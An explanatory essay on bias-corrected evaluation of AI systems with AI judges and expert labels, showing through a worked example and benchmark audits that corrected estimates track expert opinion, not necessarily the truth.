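# Unbiased relative to experts is not unbiased relative to truth: what bias-corrected estimates measure

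## How do a few expert labels correct many model judgments?

Bias-corrected evaluation is a family of statistical methods for measuring how well an AI system performs when human experts can check only a small part of its output. A second AI model grades every output, and experts grade a small random sample. The average difference between the expert and model grades on that sample is then used to adjust the overall score from the second model. The best-known version, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023, but its arithmetic comes from survey sampling and is much older. An alternative formula comes from medical screening in the 1970s. Both guarantee that, with enough data, the adjusted score approaches the one the experts would have produced if they had graded every output. That score is correct if the experts are right, as this section assumes.

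### Scarce experts and cheap judges

Experts are slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more than experts can read. US physicians send more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare its answers with those of three general-purpose models. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons in total, which is a large study for the field but only about one comparison for every thousand questions OpenEvidence receives in a day.

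Experts need more time to grade longer tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, and an expert needed more than an hour, on average, to grade one comparison. In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI test in which AI systems try to replicate machine-learning papers, an expert can need tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

The usual substitute is an AI judge (also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder"), a language model that receives the task, the output and some grading instructions, and returns a grade. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared such a judge with small groups of nonexperts at grading student essays and biology answers. The judge was at least as accurate and, by the report's rough estimate, took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

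Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes tend to be in the same direction. In the study by Feng and colleagues, AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the rest of the ranking. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so generously that its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1). *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a different bias in judges that checked AI-written feedback on high-school programming exercises. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their raw scores overrated the systems that wrote it.

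Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by swapping the order of the two answers being compared, which should not affect the verdict. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the much stronger MiniMax models still did so in 12% to 15%.

### Three labels and one example

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 outputs from some system and wants to know how many are failures. Each output has three labels, all of them 1 for "failure" and 0 for "no failure":

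- T, the true label, is 1 if the output really is a failure, whoever looks at it.
- H, the expert label, is what a human expert says about the output, or would say if asked.
- J, the judge label, is what the AI judge says.

The mean of a column of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so the mean of T is the true failure rate. This is the estimand, the quantity the developer's estimate is meant to measure. An estimate can miss its estimand because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimand and the estimate's average over many repeated samples. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the estimand in 95% of repetitions, provided that the estimate is unbiased. The method calculates the margin of error from the variance, so it doesn't account for unmeasured bias.

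Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs (10%) are failures and the other 90,000 are sound. The judge flags 95% of the failures (its catch rate, or sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs (its false-alarm rate, or one minus specificity). It therefore flags 9,500 failures and 1,800 sound outputs, 11,300 in all, which gives a failure rate of 11.3%.

This judge labels 97.7% of the outputs correctly, but its average is still off by 1.3 percentage points because it raises 1,800 false alarms and misses only 500 failures. Agreement rates are a poor guide to this bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth 97.7% of the time can be biased by up to 2.3 points in either direction.

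The size of the bias depends on the failure rate itself, so it can't be measured once and subtracted from every later estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work this out in detail in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the error rates above, the judge overstates any failure rate below about 29% and understates any rate above it. If the developer improved the system until only 1% of outputs failed, the same judge would flag 2.9% as failures, almost three times the true rate.

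Collecting more judge labels does not help either. With 100,000 labels, the usual 95% interval around the raw average runs from about 11.1% to 11.5%, and the true value lies well outside it. A million labels would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered on the same wrong number.

### The correction, step by step

The developer picks 1,000 of the outputs at random and has experts label them. These labels are the expert anchor, the small set used to correct the judge. Assume for now that the experts are perfect, so H = T on every output.

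Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label as follows. Average J over all the outputs. Then, on the labelled outputs only, average the difference H − J. Add the two:

bias-corrected estimate = (average of J over the many) + (average of H − J over the few)

In the example, the first average is 11.3%. The second average uses a random sample of 1,000 outputs, which would typically contain 100 failures and 900 sound outputs. The judge misses 5 of the failures, so H − J is +1 for each of them. It wrongly flags 18 of the sound outputs, so H − J is −1 for each of those. The expert and the judge agree on the other 977 outputs, where the difference is zero. The second average is therefore (5 − 18)/1,000, or −1.3 percentage points, and adding it to the first gives an estimated failure rate of 10%.

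A real sample will rarely be so typical. The judge might miss 7 failures and raise 15 false alarms, in which case the correction is only −0.8 points and the estimate comes out at 10.5%. The claim is that such accidents average out, and the proof takes two lines. Because the labelled outputs are a random sample, the average of H − J among them equals, over many repetitions, its mean over all outputs. Hence

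expected estimate = mean(J) + mean(H − J)

= mean(J) + mean(H) − mean(J) = mean(H).

The formula adds the judge's mean once and subtracts it once, so any bias in it cancels. This holds however accurate the judge is and whatever kinds of mistakes it makes. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who acknowledge this, extended the idea from averages to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and let any machine-learning model supply the predictions.

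Random sampling does real work in the proof. Suppose that the developer, to save effort, asked experts to check only outputs that the judge had flagged. Of every 113 flagged outputs 18 are sound, so the average of H − J in that sample would be about −15.9 points, and the "corrected" failure rate would be −4.6%. The missed failures never reach an expert, and the sample makes the judge look far more trigger-happy than it is. (Selective sampling is workable if one knows each output's chance of selection and weights it accordingly, but the plain formula does not do that.)

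### What the judge is still good for

If the judge's mean cancels, one might wonder why anybody should bother with the judge at all. The answer lies in the variance. With n expert labels and N judge labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (H − J) / n + variance of J / N ).

N is very large, so the second term is negligible. The first depends on how much H − J varies, and when the judge usually agrees with the experts, H − J is nearly always zero, so it varies little. In the running example, the margin is about 1 percentage point, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 11%. If the developer had ignored the judge and averaged only the 1,000 expert labels, the estimate would also have been unbiased, but its margin would have been 1.9 points. Matching the corrected estimate's margin that way would take almost 3,800 expert labels.

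A bad judge does harm through the same term. One that flagged outputs by tossing a coin would leave the estimate unbiased but widen the margin to 3.6 points, about twice what the experts achieve on their own. *PPI++* (2023) repairs this with a weight, λ, that sets how far the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = (average of H over the few) + λ × (average of J over the many − average of J over the few)

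Setting λ = 1 gives the estimator above, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' average alone. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of J have the same expected value, so the analyst can choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. That λ is 0 for the coin-tossing judge and about 0.83 for the judge in the example, where it reduces the margin to 0.9 points.

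Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many judge labels are available. The running example does better because its judge is right on 97.7% of outputs, while the system succeeds on only 90%. The limit applies when a newly released model is better than every available judge, which is where developers would most like help. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the number of expert labels needed fell by more than half only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones.

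### Inverting the judge's error rates

The other common correction uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, addressed the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. The share of outputs that the judge flags equals the catch rate times the failure rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of sound outputs. Solving for the failure rate gives (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate), which in the example is (11.3 − 2)/(95 − 2), or 10% again. Here the expert labels are used to estimate the two rates. Lee and colleagues recommend this method for AI judges because it still works when the labelled outputs contain a different proportion of failures from the rest, as long as the two rates are the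 same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. However, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large random samples the Rogan-Gladen method always has the higher variance of the two. The difference is very small with a good judge, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the formula becomes unstable as the catch rate approaches the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. For judges as lenient as those in *Beyond Consensus*, that difference is below 0.25, so any sampling error in the share flagged grows more than fourfold.

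### The assumption about the expert

Both corrections assume that the expert labels are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the labelled data "gold-standard", a natural term for the laboratory measurements they had in mind. Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that any disagreement among the humans is absent or already resolved. Dev and colleagues also score their judges against expert grades, but they caution that human graders make errors.

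The two-line proof shows that the estimate centres on the mean of H, and it does not involve T. In the running example, the mean of H equals the true failure rate of 10% only because the expert is assumed to label every output correctly.

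## What does the corrected estimate measure when experts make mistakes?

The corrected estimate measures the failure rate that the experts would have reported if they had labelled every output. If the experts make mistakes, that rate can differ from the true failure rate, and improving the judge will not remove the difference.

### The bias that the correction leaves in place

The expected estimate is the mean of H whether or not the experts are right. Adding and subtracting the mean of T gives

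expected estimate = mean(H) = mean(T) + mean(H − T).

The first term on the right is what the developer wants to know, and the second is the experts' own bias. J appears in neither term, so the correction removes the judge's bias relative to the experts but does not change the experts' bias relative to the truth.

H − T is −1 for a failure that the expert misses, +1 for a sound output that the expert flags, and 0 for every other output. Hence

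bias = (experts' false-alarm rate × share of sound outputs) − (experts' miss rate × share of failures),

where the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the same formula, for correct answers instead of failures, in an appendix on imperfect human checking.

The bias also has a simple upper limit. Since H − T is never larger than 1 in size, and is zero whenever the expert is right, its average can't exceed the share of outputs that the expert gets wrong:

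|mean(H) − mean(T)| ≤ P(H ≠ T).

Experts who label 95% of outputs correctly can therefore shift the estimate by at most 5 percentage points, and the shift is that large only if all their errors go the same way. This limit is useful when failures are common, but much less so when they are rare. If 1% of outputs fail, an expert who labels every output as sound is right 99% of the time, yet the estimated failure rate is zero.

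The bias vanishes when the experts' misses and false alarms are equal in number, even if the experts are often wrong. Experts who missed 5,000 of the 10,000 failures in the running example and wrongly flagged 5,000 of the 90,000 sound outputs would mislabel a tenth of all outputs, but the corrected estimate would still centre on 10%. With those error rates, misses and false alarms balance only when 10% of outputs fail. If the developer improved the system until 1% of outputs failed, experts with the same error rates would report 6%.

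Random mistakes don't cancel out either. Suppose that experts mislabel 5% of failures and 5% of sound outputs at random. If sound outputs are nine times as common as failures, false alarms outnumber misses nine to one, and the estimate comes out at 14% when the true failure rate is 10%.

### The example with fallible experts

In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, suppose half of the 10,000 failures are visible, such as a program that crashes, and half are hidden, such as a security flaw in a program that runs well. Experts usually catch visible failures and miss hidden ones. In this example, they catch 90% of the visible failures and 10% of the hidden ones, and wrongly flag 1% of the sound outputs. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy; the next section covers measured ones. The judge has the same error rates as before and catches 95% of each kind of failure.

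| | Outputs | Experts would flag | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 |
| Hidden failures | 5,000 | 500 | 4,750 |
| Sound outputs | 90,000 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 | 11,300 |

The developer draws 1,000 outputs at random and has the experts label them. In a typical sample, the judge flags about 65 outputs that the experts pass, and the experts flag about 11 that the judge passes. The average of H − J is (11 − 65)/1,000, or −5.4 points, and adding it to the judge's 11.3% gives an estimated failure rate of 5.9%. The 95% interval runs from about 4.2% to 7.6%, which is below the true failure rate of 10%.

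The raw judge's estimate of 11.3% was off by 1.3 percentage points, and the correction increased the error to 4.1 points. Nearly three-quarters of the 65 outputs that lowered the estimate were real failures that the judge had flagged and the experts had missed.

These experts would look reliable, since they label 94.1% of the outputs correctly and are right 85% of the time when they flag one. They catch only 50% of failures overall, but the developer can't see this because nobody has a list of the failures they missed. This catch rate also depends on the mix of failures. If only a quarter of the failures were hidden, the same experts would catch 70% of all failures and the estimate would be 7.9%.

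### More labels, more judgments, a better weight

Suppose the developer pays for 10,000 expert labels instead of 1,000. The interval shrinks to roughly 5.3% to 6.5%. If the experts labelled all 100,000 outputs, there would be no sampling error and the estimate would be exactly 5.9%.

The intervals contain the truth less often as the sample grows. With 100 expert labels, the nominal 95% interval is so wide that it includes the true value of 10% about two times in three. With 1,000 labels, it does so less than one time in a hundred. By then, squared bias accounts for about 96% of the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth), so greater precision could reduce that error by at most about 4%.

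Additional judge labels reduce only a variance term that was already negligible. The weight λ on the judge, from *PPI++*, doesn't help either. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ leaves the estimate centred on the mean of whatever quantity is expensive to observe, here H. Tuning λ to minimize the variance would lower λ from 0.83 to about 0.41, because the judge now disagrees with the experts more often, and disagreement lowers λ whichever of them is wrong. The interval would narrow to about 4.7% to 7.1%.

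Even with a perfect judge, the corrected estimate would be wrong. If J equalled T on every output, the judge's raw average would be the true rate of 10%, and the correction would move it to 5.9%.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show the same thing in a simulation, where they set the true values. They used a method closely related to prediction-powered inference that social scientists use for regressions. In each run, an automated classifier labelled 50,000 items, and two simulated human coders labelled a random tenth of them. Some items were hard for both the coders and the classifier. Chew and Williams then estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. The estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, whether they corrected the classifier against the coders' majority label or used the uncorrected labels of the classifier or a single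 coder. None of the 95% intervals contained the true value in 1,000 runs of each of three scenarios. Chew and Williams explain that the estimate corrected against the coders' majority label "inherits bias in that label".

In their results for a plain average, the true share was about 43%, a level at which misses and false alarms roughly balanced. Averaged across runs, the estimate corrected against the coders was within a percentage point of the truth in every scenario. But the 95% intervals contained the truth in only 82% of runs in the easiest scenario and 43% in the hardest. This is probably because each run used newly drawn coders, some stricter and some more lenient, whose biases cancelled across runs but not within any one run. A developer hires only one panel, so there are no other panels to cancel out that panel's bias.

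Even small errors by the expert can make the corrected estimate's intervals unreliable. Chew and Williams propose a remedy in which an expert adjudicator settles some of the coders' labels. With a perfect adjudicator, 94% of the remedy's intervals contained the true slope, about as often as intended. When they let the adjudicator err on 5% of items, three times as often on one side of the variable under study as on the other, that share fell to about 78%.

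### When the judge is better than the expert

The developer in the example can observe one thing about bias, the gap between the judge's average and the experts'. That gap is a difference between two biases:

mean(J) − mean(H) = (judge's bias) − (experts' bias)

5.4 = 1.3 − (−4.1).

The correction treats all 5.4 points as the judge's bias, so in large samples it improves on the judge's raw estimate only when the experts' bias is smaller in size than the judge's. Experts can be less accurate than the judge and still be less biased. The experts described earlier, who missed 5,000 failures and raised 5,000 false alarms, were right on only 90% of outputs, against 97.7% for the judge, but correcting against them would still have helped because their errors balanced. When an expert's errors mostly go in one direction, however, they add up instead of cancelling, so a judge that is clearly more accurate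 than that expert will usually be less biased too.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about medical images, used an AI judge, gpt-5-mini, to mark the answers. For 128,613 answers to closed questions, a program also checked whether the text matched the official answer. The judge and the program disagreed on 2,682 of them. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of these disagreements and found that the judge was right in 91.3%, because the program mishandled synonyms and formatting. A correction that used the program as its reference would have counted every disagreement as an error by the judge, and would have been wrong about roughly nine in ten of them. The program was a crude reference and the reviewer was not a clinician, so this example doesn't measure how often AI judges outdo experts. To measure that, someone would have to review the disagreements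 between judge and experts and decide who was right, a step the correction formula does not include.

A small gap isn't reassuring either. If the judge missed the same hidden failures as the experts and raised about as many false alarms, both averages would be about 5.9% and the correction would be close to zero. The developer would probably take this as good news about the judge.

### The judge's error rates are rates of agreement

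Developers use expert labels to measure how good the judge is, as well as to correct the average. The judge in the example catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. If it is scored against labels from experts who make mistakes, it will appear to catch 81% of failures and wrongly flag 6.9% of sound outputs.

These figures come from the 1,000 labelled outputs. The experts flag 59, of which 50 are real failures and 9 are sound. The judge flags 47 or 48 of the 50 and almost none of the 9, so it agrees with about 81% of the experts' flags. The experts pass the other 941 outputs, including 50 failures they missed. The judge flags 47 or 48 of those failures and about 18 of the 891 sound outputs, so it flags roughly 65 of the 941, or 6.9%.

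Medical statisticians know this problem as imperfect gold standard bias. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give formulas for it. Write D for the judge's true catch rate minus its true false-alarm rate, here 0.93. In the terms used here, the formulas are

apparent catch rate = true catch rate − D × (share of sound outputs × experts' false-alarm rate) / mean(H)

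apparent false-alarm rate = true false-alarm rate + D × (share of failures × experts' miss rate) / (1 − mean(H)).

The experts' false alarms lower the judge's apparent catch rate, and their misses raise its apparent false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, even a few false alarms can lower the apparent catch rate a lot, because they make up a large part of everything the experts flag. In the example, experts who wrongly flag just 1% of sound outputs lower the judge's apparent catch rate by 14 points.

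These formulas assume conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, whether the expert errs gives no information about whether the judge errs. The example satisfies this because the judge catches visible and hidden failures equally often. Under this assumption, a judge that beats chance can only look worse than it is. If the judge and experts tend to make the same mistakes, Subtil and colleagues show that an extra term has the opposite effect, and the judge can look better than it is. For example, a judge that copied the experts' labels exactly would appear to catch 100% of failures with no false alarms, but would actually catch only half of the failures.

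Choi and colleagues likewise point out that an AI judge's error rates, when calculated from human labels, describe agreement with the human, who may be wrong. This matters for the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's two error rates. With the true rates, it would return 10%, but only the apparent rates are available, and they give (11.3 − 6.94)/(80.81 − 6.94), or 5.9% again. The two corrections agree because both reconstruct the mean of H.

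Fallible experts also undermine the main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen method, which is that the labelled outputs can have a different share of failures from the outputs being evaluated. True error rates can carry over from one set of outputs to another, but apparent ones do not, because both of the formulas above depend on the share of failures. Suppose the developer applies the rates of 80.81% and 6.94% to an improved system on which 1% of outputs fail, half of them hidden as before. The judge flags 2.9% of that system's outputs, and the formula returns a failure rate of −5.4%. The experts would have reported about 1.5%, so the estimate is biased relative to the experts as well as to the truth.

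*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured quality depends on the people it is measured against. The paper uses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries in which three experts and five crowdworkers each rated every summary. One AI judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Moving from the smallest model in the judge's family to one 64 times as large raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

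Human labels are usually checked by measuring whether raters on the same panel agree with one another. Both panels passed this check comfortably, so it would not have revealed that the crowdworkers' ratings hardly varied with which of the 16 summarization systems had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did. A bias-corrected comparison anchored on the crowdworkers would be unbiased for the crowdworkers' opinion and would find the 16 systems about equally good. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The panels also followed different procedures (the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores), so expertise may not be the only reason their ratings differed.

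### "True", "gold" and "ground truth"

If users of these methods take the corrected estimate for the truth, the vocabulary is part of the reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues say they use "labeled" and "gold-standard" interchangeably. They call their estimate of an average unbiased for a target they define as the mean of the observed label. This is correct, but readers who have just seen the labels called gold-standard can easily take it as a claim about reality. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also opens with gold-standard labels, and its first example is experts sorting cells into types, which is a matter of judgment.

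In work on AI judges, the human label replaces the laboratory measurement. Lee and colleagues describe their calibration data as "true labels from human evaluators". Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects an AI judge of search results against "human ground truth" and calls the method "provably unbiased regardless of the LLM judge's error profile". That is true, but it doesn't account for errors in the human labels, which can still bias the estimate relative to the truth.

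Expert mistakes have more serious consequences in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. The paper treats the human label as the "ground-truth correctness label" and its mean as the "true failure rate", and describes a successful test as "a statistical guarantee that the model is safe". The method caps the probability of certifying an unsafe model at a level the user chooses, say 5%. With the experts in the running example and a threshold of 9%, the test would certify the system in most samples of 1,000 labels, although 10% of its outputs fail. More labels would make this mistake almost certain.

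Other papers use more careful wording. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the term "human-reference observations", which doesn't imply that the observations are true. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) lists "human annotations contain no errors" as a numbered assumption, notes that it is common in the literature, and then tries to relax it.

The theorems in the method papers are correct under the assumption that the human labels are correct, and most of the papers state this assumption openly. It is also reasonable for a method to remove one source of error without removing every other. Lee and colleagues define their target as accuracy "with respect to human judgment", and the corrected estimate works as they claim for that target. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains that prediction-powered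 inference and related methods need gold-standard labels because they assume nothing about the AI's errors. Egami and Shin's own method doesn't need those labels, but it has to make assumptions about the AI's errors instead. Choi and colleagues suggest treating the perfect-human assumption as a way to work out what a trusted label would be worth if one were available.

Problems start when someone reports a result about mean(H) as a failure rate. Chew and Williams show how to distinguish the two. For subjective tasks, they define the true label as whatever the adjudication procedure would assign, and they add that any claim about an objective quantity requires the further assumption that the procedure captures that quantity. For the developer in the example, this means assuming that mean(H − T) is close to zero. The developer can't test this assumption with the 100,000 judge labels and 1,000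 expert labels, because they don't include T.

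## How often are experts wrong, and in which direction?

Measuring mean(H − T) requires rechecking expert labels against a more reliable reference. Researchers have done this most often with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of audited items with flaws ranged from almost zero to 60%, and most of the flaws caused correct answers to count as failures.

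Many benchmarks come with an answer key, which is an expert label written in advance. H is 1 when a system's answer doesn't match the key. If the key is wrong, a correct answer gets H = 1 although T = 0, which is a false alarm. A wrong key produces a miss only when the system gives the same wrong answer.

### The 2021 audit

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained classifier's predictions, and five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item (or a random sample of them in the two largest sets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 5.8% in ImageNet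 (photographs) and 10% in QuickDraw (doodles). These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels the program didn't flag.

The audit is weak evidence about experts because many of the original labels came from crowdworkers or automatic collection, and crowdworkers also did the checking. The checkers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on the program's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them. The finding that the errors were mostly systematic, with one category repeatedly mistaken for a similar one, has held up better. Larger classifiers had learned these mistakes. On the mislabelled items, they scored higher than smaller classifiers when Northcutt and colleagues used the original labels, but lower with the corrected ones.

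### Answer keys written by experts

*Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI systems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every question. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the rest, which produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose correctness nobody could settle.

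Not all of the 1,143 are wrong answers, since some repairs changed only the worked solution. But most answer defects were plain errors rather than vagueness or bad formatting, including 71% of those in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. After the repairs, the scores of leading models rose by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed.

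Some of the corrections are open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the draft is accepted if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences on real hardware. The revised answer is always, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the test could defend the original. AI models also proposed some of the corrections, so part of the gain may come from changing the keys to be closer to the answers that models tend to give.

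*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, an article in The Decoder, describes another audit of the exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and found 18%. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. The makers had also accepted only questions that leading AI models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. Error rates on this exam are therefore a poor guide to how often experts err in routine work.

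Reviewers have found far fewer problems in other answer keys. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, selected from a larger set for their quality. New experts reviewed them for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) and marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because they seriously disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original reviewers had already doubted the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked three statistics exams and found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions for high-school students, and none in the introductory college and doctoral exams. The check covered only questions where at most one tested model's answer matched the key, so it would have missed a wrong key that several models agreed with.

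### Audits that look only at failures

Several of the highest figures come from audits of items that a model got wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physics PhD students attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model.

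That is at least 43% of the 202 questions. However, across the four benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited this way, two students reviewed 196 of the failures and disagreed about 56, and a third review settled the disagreements. The students also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

With the 86 questions removed, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise comes from which questions were removed. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%, regardless of what was wrong with them. Nobody audited the 104 questions that the model had passed, so the audit could reveal answer keys that reject right answers but not those that accept wrong ones.

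For two other benchmarks in the same study, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them. They reviewed all 50 questions in a condensed-matter theory set and found flaws in 30. In CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, they reviewed the 56 for which suitable experts were available and found flaws in 21. Each question had only one reviewer. The specialists repaired 29 of the 30 flawed condensed-matter questions and dropped the other. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that set rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader and almost the same questions. This is better evidence that flawed materials had hidden correct work, although a repaired question may also be easier to understand.

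The model's score on CritPt rose even more, from 32.3% to 87.5%, but expert error explains little of that rise. The model already scored 82.6% on the unrepaired questions once the reviewers had supplied their own answers and grading. Automatic graders also caused most of the wrongly rejected answers on two other benchmarks because they failed to recognise equivalent formulas. These grading failures would occur even if the experts made no errors.

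Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source projects, and three engineers had screened each one for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty despite the earlier screening. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

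OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a software filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% broken.

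This audit also examined whether incomplete work could pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers named tests that checked too little as the most common fault, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. So errors in the lenient direction exist, and reviewers have to look for them on purpose.

All of this evidence concerns references written before the system produced anything. When an expert instead reviews a finished output, any fault the expert overlooks becomes a miss. The hidden failures in the running example are misses of this kind, and we can't tell from audits of answer keys how common they are.

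### When the better reference is another panel

In medicine, doctors' judgments are often checked against those of other doctors. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much a conclusion can depend on which group one believes. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student did this twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The classifier was deliberately mediocre and agreed with the labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays on 70% of the images.

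By the repository's labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the repository's labels. The grading scale runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. The new panel assigned grade 1 to 23 of the 50 images, although the researchers had excluded images that the repository graded 1. On the remaining 27, the students scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with AI help, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Two secondary tests still detected a small benefit.

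It is tempting to conclude that bad labels had created the benefit of the AI, but the data tell a more complicated story. On the same 27 images, the old labels also show a small, non-significant gain. The original benefit was concentrated on the 23 doubtful images, so leaving them out did more to shrink it than relabelling the others. Yet when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as all healthy or all diseased, the gain wasn't significant either way. On those images, the classifier had steered students towards the repository's verdict, which the new panel considered doubtful. (Some of them may have no single correct grade, which is a different problem from error.)

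The direction of the repository's errors is just as uncertain. The new panel found disease in five images labeled healthy in the repository, and no healthy knees among those labeled diseased. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and it could have causes other than a tendency to miss disease in the original labels. All 25 "healthy" images were next to the boundary, whereas ten of the "diseased" ones were clearly beyond it, and the new panel graded more severely overall.

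The new panel's members also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the simpler question of healthy or diseased. They settled their differences by discussion, and images with identical sets of ratings sometimes ended up with different grades. Their labels are an alternative reference, and the study had no later information about the patients' health to determine which panel was closer to the truth. The study does show that a finding with p = 0.002 can depend on which experts supplied the labels.

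### Slips, gaps in knowledge and shared habits

Whether expert errors average out depends on their cause. The audits mostly classify errors by form, so nobody knows how common each cause is, but their examples suggest what some of the causes are.

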